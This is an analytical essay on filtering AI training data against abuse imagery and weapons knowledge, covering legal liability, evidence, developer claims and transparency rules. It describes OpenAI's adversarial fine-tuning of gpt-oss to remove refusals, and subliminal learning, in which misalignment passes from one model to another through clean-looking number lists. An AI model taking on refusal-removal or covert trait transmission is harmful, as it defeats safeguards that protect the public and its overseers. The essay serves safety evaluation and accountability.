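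If so, clean data would not be a complete defence, because releasing the model without other safeguards could itself be careless. A company that blames recombination to play down the abuse images in its data is also admitting that its model could produce such images from lawful material, which the company should have known.

Developers have several replies. One is that a foreseeable risk does not make every precaution reasonable. In 1947, the US judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent if

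B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Removing all pictures of children from the training data would impose a large burden, because many people have good reasons to want pictures of children. Checking outputs on the company's own servers costs much less, so a company that offers a model online without such checks has a weaker excuse. When the weights are public, users can simply switch the checks off, and the realistic alternative is to leave out one of the components.

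In US product liability cases, the claimant often has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Stable Diffusion 2 is some evidence that leaving pornography out of the training data was feasible, although it may also have been worse at drawing people than the earlier version. US courts generally don't accept a later improvement as proof that the earlier product was defective, but they may admit evidence of the improvement if the company denies that it was feasible.

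A developer can also blame the user, who committed the crime. This defence is strong when the crime was a surprise, but much weaker if the risk of that crime is what made the release careless. Evidence about recombination helps to show that the release was careless for this reason. Companies may also argue that a model's output is speech and not a product, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed some product liability claims over a chatbot to go forward.

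Causation is a bigger obstacle for a claimant who blames the developer for leaving direct examples in the data. In the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, 20.6% of the pictures were unsafe when the training data included the original unsafe images, and 16.6% were unsafe without them. If including those images never prevented an unsafe picture, the share of unsafe pictures that they caused is

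(20.6 − 16.6) / 20.6 ≈ 19%.

A civil claimant usually has to show that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the harm. A 19% chance that the direct examples caused a particular picture would not be enough. That chance would exceed 50% only if the rate with the direct examples were more than double the rate without them. Some US courts have used this test of doubled risk in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. The figures are only an illustration, since the experiment covered lawful content.

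A claim that the developer should have removed a component might pass the causation test. Creţu and colleagues cut the success rate for their proxy by more than half when they removed most pictures of children. Causation is easier to prove here than in a claim that the developer should have removed only the direct examples. But the claimant would also have to persuade the court that a reasonable developer would sell a model that is bad at drawing children, which is harder than showing that the developer should have removed the direct examples.

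### When a developer's own words are the problem

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising, and it expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before they make them. Some claims about filtering can be disproved without knowing where the capability came from. A single sexual image in the training data disproves a company's claim that the data contain none, and a single sexual image generated by the model disproves a claim that it cannot produce them. Evidence about origin is necessary when a company claims that its model did not learn something from prohibited material, or that filtering removed a capability.

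For the most capable models, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer's test records could matter even if its statement turned out to be wrong.

### Proving it without the training data

The claimant normally has the burden of proof, even though the developer has the training data. In both Munich cases, the companies did not dispute that they had trained on the songs, so GEMA did not have to prove it, which would have been the hardest step. The court mentioned that when the training data are unknown, researchers can look at how confidently a model produces a text. As with membership inference, an expert would also need comparable texts that the developer certainly did not use.

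In a US lawsuit, the parties can demand relevant documents and ask to inspect the training data under confidentiality rules. Abuse images are harder to inspect because neither side's experts can simply take copies. In federal criminal cases, such images must stay under the control of the government or the court. The parties in a civil case would probably have to compare digital fingerprints of the images and have an authorized organization check any matches.

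The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A summary of sources can show that a developer used a certain collection, but not whether that collection contained a particular picture.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives claimants more help. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly includes software. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or causation if the claimant shows that it is likely and that technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult. The directive covers harm such as injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, but not copyright infringement. It also excludes free and open-source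 software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which could leave out some openly released models.

The table rates each kind of evidence against the legal question it would be used to resolve. It omits offences that depend only on what a picture shows, because they require no evidence about training.

| Legal question | Data search | Memorization test | Influence scores | Removal retraining | Controlled studies of other models |
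|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer copy or possess the item? | Strong if it finds the item | Strong for long, unusual text | None, since scoring an item requires having it | None | None |
| Does the model contain a copy? | Shows only that it could | Strong if the model reproduces the work | Weak | Helpful if the match disappears | Shows only that models can memorize |
| Did someone make the tool for a banned purpose? | Strong if most of the data are direct examples | Weak | Weak | Weak | None |
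| Does the output copy a protected work? | Strong evidence of access | Strong if the output is similar | Suggestive | Strong if the developer also removed near-copies | Weak |
| Did direct examples cause the harm? | Weak | Weak | Can show contribution, but not dependence | Strongest | Suggestive if the models and data are similar |
| Was the harm foreseeable with clean data? | None | None | Weak | Strong if done before release | Strong if published before release |
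| Was a statement about filtering true? | Can disprove a claim that the data were clean | Can disprove a claim that the developer removed a certain item | Weak | Strongest for a claim that filtering removed a capability | Shows only whether the claim is plausible |

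## What must a developer show to claim that filtering removed a capability?

A model can still have the forbidden capability after its developer carefully filters the training data, because the filter missed some direct examples or the model can recombine what remains. "We filtered the data" is therefore a much weaker claim than "filtering removed the capability". Several other claims fall between these two or go further, and each needs its own evidence.

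| Claim, from weakest to strongest | Evidence it needs | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| We removed known examples | A list of known items and a record of the matches | That no unlisted examples remain |
| We applied a filter with a stated recall | Results on hand-labelled items from the real training data | That the model lacks the capability |
| The model fails a test of the capability | Many attempts with provocative prompts, and normal scores on similar harmless tasks | That the model is unable and not just unwilling, or that filtering is the reason |
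| A matched unfiltered model passes the same test | Models that differ only in the filtering, with several training runs of each | That nobody can bring the capability out of the filtered model |
| The filtered model still fails after strong elicitation and further training | Attacks by skilled testers with a stated budget | That it would fail if a user supplied the missing information |
| It still fails with documents and tools | Tests with relevant papers, web search and software | That it would fail with better documents or tools |

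The number of documents a filter removed doesn't reveal how many it missed. That also depends on its recall and its precision, which is the share of removed documents that really were direct examples:

missed = removed × precision × (1 − recall) / recall.

Suppose a filter catches all 100 direct examples in a test, then removes a million documents, half of them direct examples. By the rule of three, its recall could still be as low as 97%, which would leave about 15,500 direct examples in the training data.

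By the same rule, a model that fails 300 times in a row could still succeed 1% of the time, so the developer has little evidence that a user willing to try 300 times would fail.

The claim about documents and tools covers what a user can do with the model as well as what the model has learned. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt, even though they had not learned those facts. The developer of such a model could truthfully claim to have removed the knowledge, but not to have stopped the model from helping a user who supplies it.

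### What developers have claimed

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models with public weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. This statement gives neither the filters' recall nor the amount of text they removed, so it supports only the claim that OpenAI applied filters.

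OpenAI tested the finished model much more thoroughly. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imitated an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. They trained the larger model to stop refusing requests and to research biology with a web browser. The released model had scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, so the score was not evidence that it couldn't answer them. After the extra training, it beat the human experts' baseline of 20%.

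Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, another OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk. This is good evidence that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than models already available at the time, but it doesn't show that filtering made the model safer. The attack was also incomplete because Wallace and colleagues did not train the model on the documents that the filters had removed, which they acknowledge might have improved it further.

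They did look for an effect of filtering by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general abilities. They expected gpt-oss to be worse at biology because OpenAI had roughly halved the biology in its training data, but it was not. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", and Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective.

That reading may be too strong. Wallace and colleagues identify only one difference in the data, the halving, and half of a very large collection may be enough to learn from. If o4-mini's data had also passed through the GPT-4o filters, the comparison could not have shown what those filters did. The two models may also have differed in many other ways.

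A matched unfiltered model would have shown whether filtering removed the capability. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, and the smaller one took slightly more than a tenth as many. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, training an unfiltered version would have cost about $4.2 million for the larger model and a little over $400,000 for the smaller.

More recent statements are no stronger. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from the training data of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter language model with public weights, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future models. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and rates Beam's effect on weapons risks as limited compared with similar open models. These findings help someone decide whether to release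 the model, but they are not evidence that filtering removed a capability, and Reflection does not claim they are.

The evidence a developer needs depends on how it words its claim. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI writes that its classifiers "help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful content, including sexual content involving minors, which could be true even if the filter misses some of it. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes filtering for child sexual abuse material "to ensure the exclusion of illegal content". If that phrase describes the filter's result rather than its purpose, Google would need to show that the filter missed nothing.

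### The pledge to keep two kinds of material apart

In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that works on responsible technology, announced child-safety commitments by AI companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI. The companies promised to avoid data sources with a known risk of containing child sexual abuse material, and to detect, remove and report any they found, measures that address memorized exposure.

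Another promise in the pledge concerns recombination. The companies promised to address the risk of having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content in the data for image, video and audio models. The obvious way is to keep the two apart, so that no model learns both components. A company could remove every known abuse image and still break this promise, or partly keep it by removing most adult pornography while missing some abuse images.

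The pledge doesn't specify how complete the separation must be. A company might train a model on pictures of children and later fine-tune it on adult pornography, so that the model learns from both even though the datasets are separate. When the weights are public, a user can do the same. The evidence should therefore cover every stage of training and every ready-made component, and a claim of separation should be limited to the model as released.

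One practical advantage of separation is that a developer can test it lawfully. The developer cannot ask the model for the prohibited combination, but it can check whether the model can produce adult nudity. If the model fails even after strong elicitation, while still drawing clothed adults and children well, it probably lacks one of the components. This failure would also be some evidence against memorized exposure, because a model that had learned from abuse images would probably have learned something about nudity too.

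### Traits that pass through clean data

A model can sometimes pick up a trait from data that contains no sign of it, so a filter for prohibited content can miss the data responsible. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one language model, the teacher, a trait such as a fondness for owls. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers and kept only the answers that were short lists of numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

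The effect extended beyond harmless preferences to misalignment. Fine-tuning on insecure code had made one teacher generally misaligned. Although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, its student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with none for the original model.

Transmission generally worked only when the teacher and student had started from the same weights, and a short calculation suggests why. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and J the table of how the model's outputs respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J Δ_T. One step of training the student to imitate them changes its weights by

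Δ_S = α JᵀJ Δ_T, so Δ_T · Δ_S = α ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0,

where α is the step size. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the training data are about. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond to them differently and the guarantee disappears.

This is a real but fairly narrow gap in a claim that synthetic training data were clean. The experiments with language models covered preferences and misalignment. They did not test whether technical knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, can pass through lists of numbers. A small image classifier did learn to recognize handwritten digits without seeing any, but only by imitating a teacher with the same starting weights. A developer can close most of the gap by generating data with an unrelated model, but would still need to check the content of the data for ordinary leakage.

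### Is filtering worth its cost?

In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided that filtering was not the right fit for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only information directly related to such weapons had "relatively small effects" on what models could do, and broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought effective filtering would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that models would become much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred to screen conversations with classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new attack.

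Kyle O'Brien, who led the biology filtering experiment, welcomed the account but asked for more evidence. He wanted to know how much useful knowledge the models lost for a given drop in dangerous capability, how sophisticated the filter was, and whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on similar subjects. In his experiment, adding more general biology had prevented most of the loss. He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or long practical tasks, and whether Anthropic had run the full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

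These questions are fair because a claim that filtering doesn't work needs much the same evidence as a claim that it does. Wei's account is compatible with Anthropic's published experiment. One could describe that experiment's result as removing a third of the model's advantage over guessing, or as a small effect.

O'Brien also suggested a way to limit the harm filtering does to science. A developer could train one model on filtered data for most users, then train a copy of it further on the removed material for registered biologists. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes work with the company AE Studio, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each version of a model needs its own training run. With the new method, only a separate module of the model learns from virology text, for example, and the developer can delete the module afterwards.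 Deleting it worked about as well as filtering in models with up to 5 billion weights. Anthropic has not used the method in its products, and it warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. It adds that filtering is expensive, makes mistakes, can lower data quality, and has to handle many languages and judgements that depend on context. These conclusions support both O'Brien's view that filtering can work and Wei's concern that it has to be broad. They aren't independent confirmation, because the report reviews existing studies, including O'Brien's, and one of its writers worked on that study.

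The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes filtering as one of the most durable defences and says it does not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. But Wei was worried about related tasks, such as legitimate research in virology. O'Brien's models were too small to show what a working scientist would lose to filtering.

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different models in mind. Filtering adds less protection when a company can screen every conversation on its own servers, so the loss to science matters more. Wei's argument is therefore much stronger for Anthropic's products than for a model like gpt-oss, whose users can remove any screening.

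### Could an outsider check the claim?

Stella Biderman, who heads the research group EleutherAI and worked with O'Brien, says AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, attributes this secrecy to competition and copyright concerns.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the summary is meant to increase transparency and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for its contents. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. A developer that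 publishes no summary risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*.

The template asks for the types of data, their rough size, the main sources, and a general description of how the developer removed illegal content. The size bands are very wide, and the middle one for images runs from 1 million to 1 billion. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers its Gemma 4 models, answers the question about illegal content by stating that the company's process "may involve" filtering out pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material. It doesn't confirm that Google did this filtering or report how well it worked.

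Other answers are similarly vague. Google was asked to list large public datasets but names none, describing them as covering "various sectors". It gives January 2025 as the latest date of data collection, but also reports using synthetic data from Gemini 3, a model family released that November. The AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026) gives the summary a C for both transparency and usefulness. The transparency grade was about average among the 38 summaries assessed in the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab's project page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has a higher count, listing 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

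Even a perfect summary would not let outsiders calculate the filter's recall or compare the model with an unfiltered one. If a developer named a public dataset, outsiders could search it for direct examples and perhaps disprove a claim that the data were clean. The Act also requires many developers to document how they filtered their data. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request but need not publish it. Most free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose a systemic risk.

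When a model's weights are public, outsiders can test much of the developer's claim. They can try to elicit the capability, fine-tune the model, and give it documents and tools. If it still fails, they have good evidence that it lacks the capability, but they can't tell whether filtering is the reason unless the developer also releases an unfiltered model. Releasing one may be unwise if the capability is dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their protein models, the removed data and their fine-tuning code for this reason.

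An independent auditor could measure a filter's recall without seeing the training data, by giving the developer a mix of prohibited and harmless documents and checking which ones the filter flags. The auditor would have to keep the documents secret beforehand and make them resemble the real data. Shared filters would make this easier, because one good test could serve every developer that used the same filter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists such filters as a priority for both weapons-related content and child sexual abuse material.
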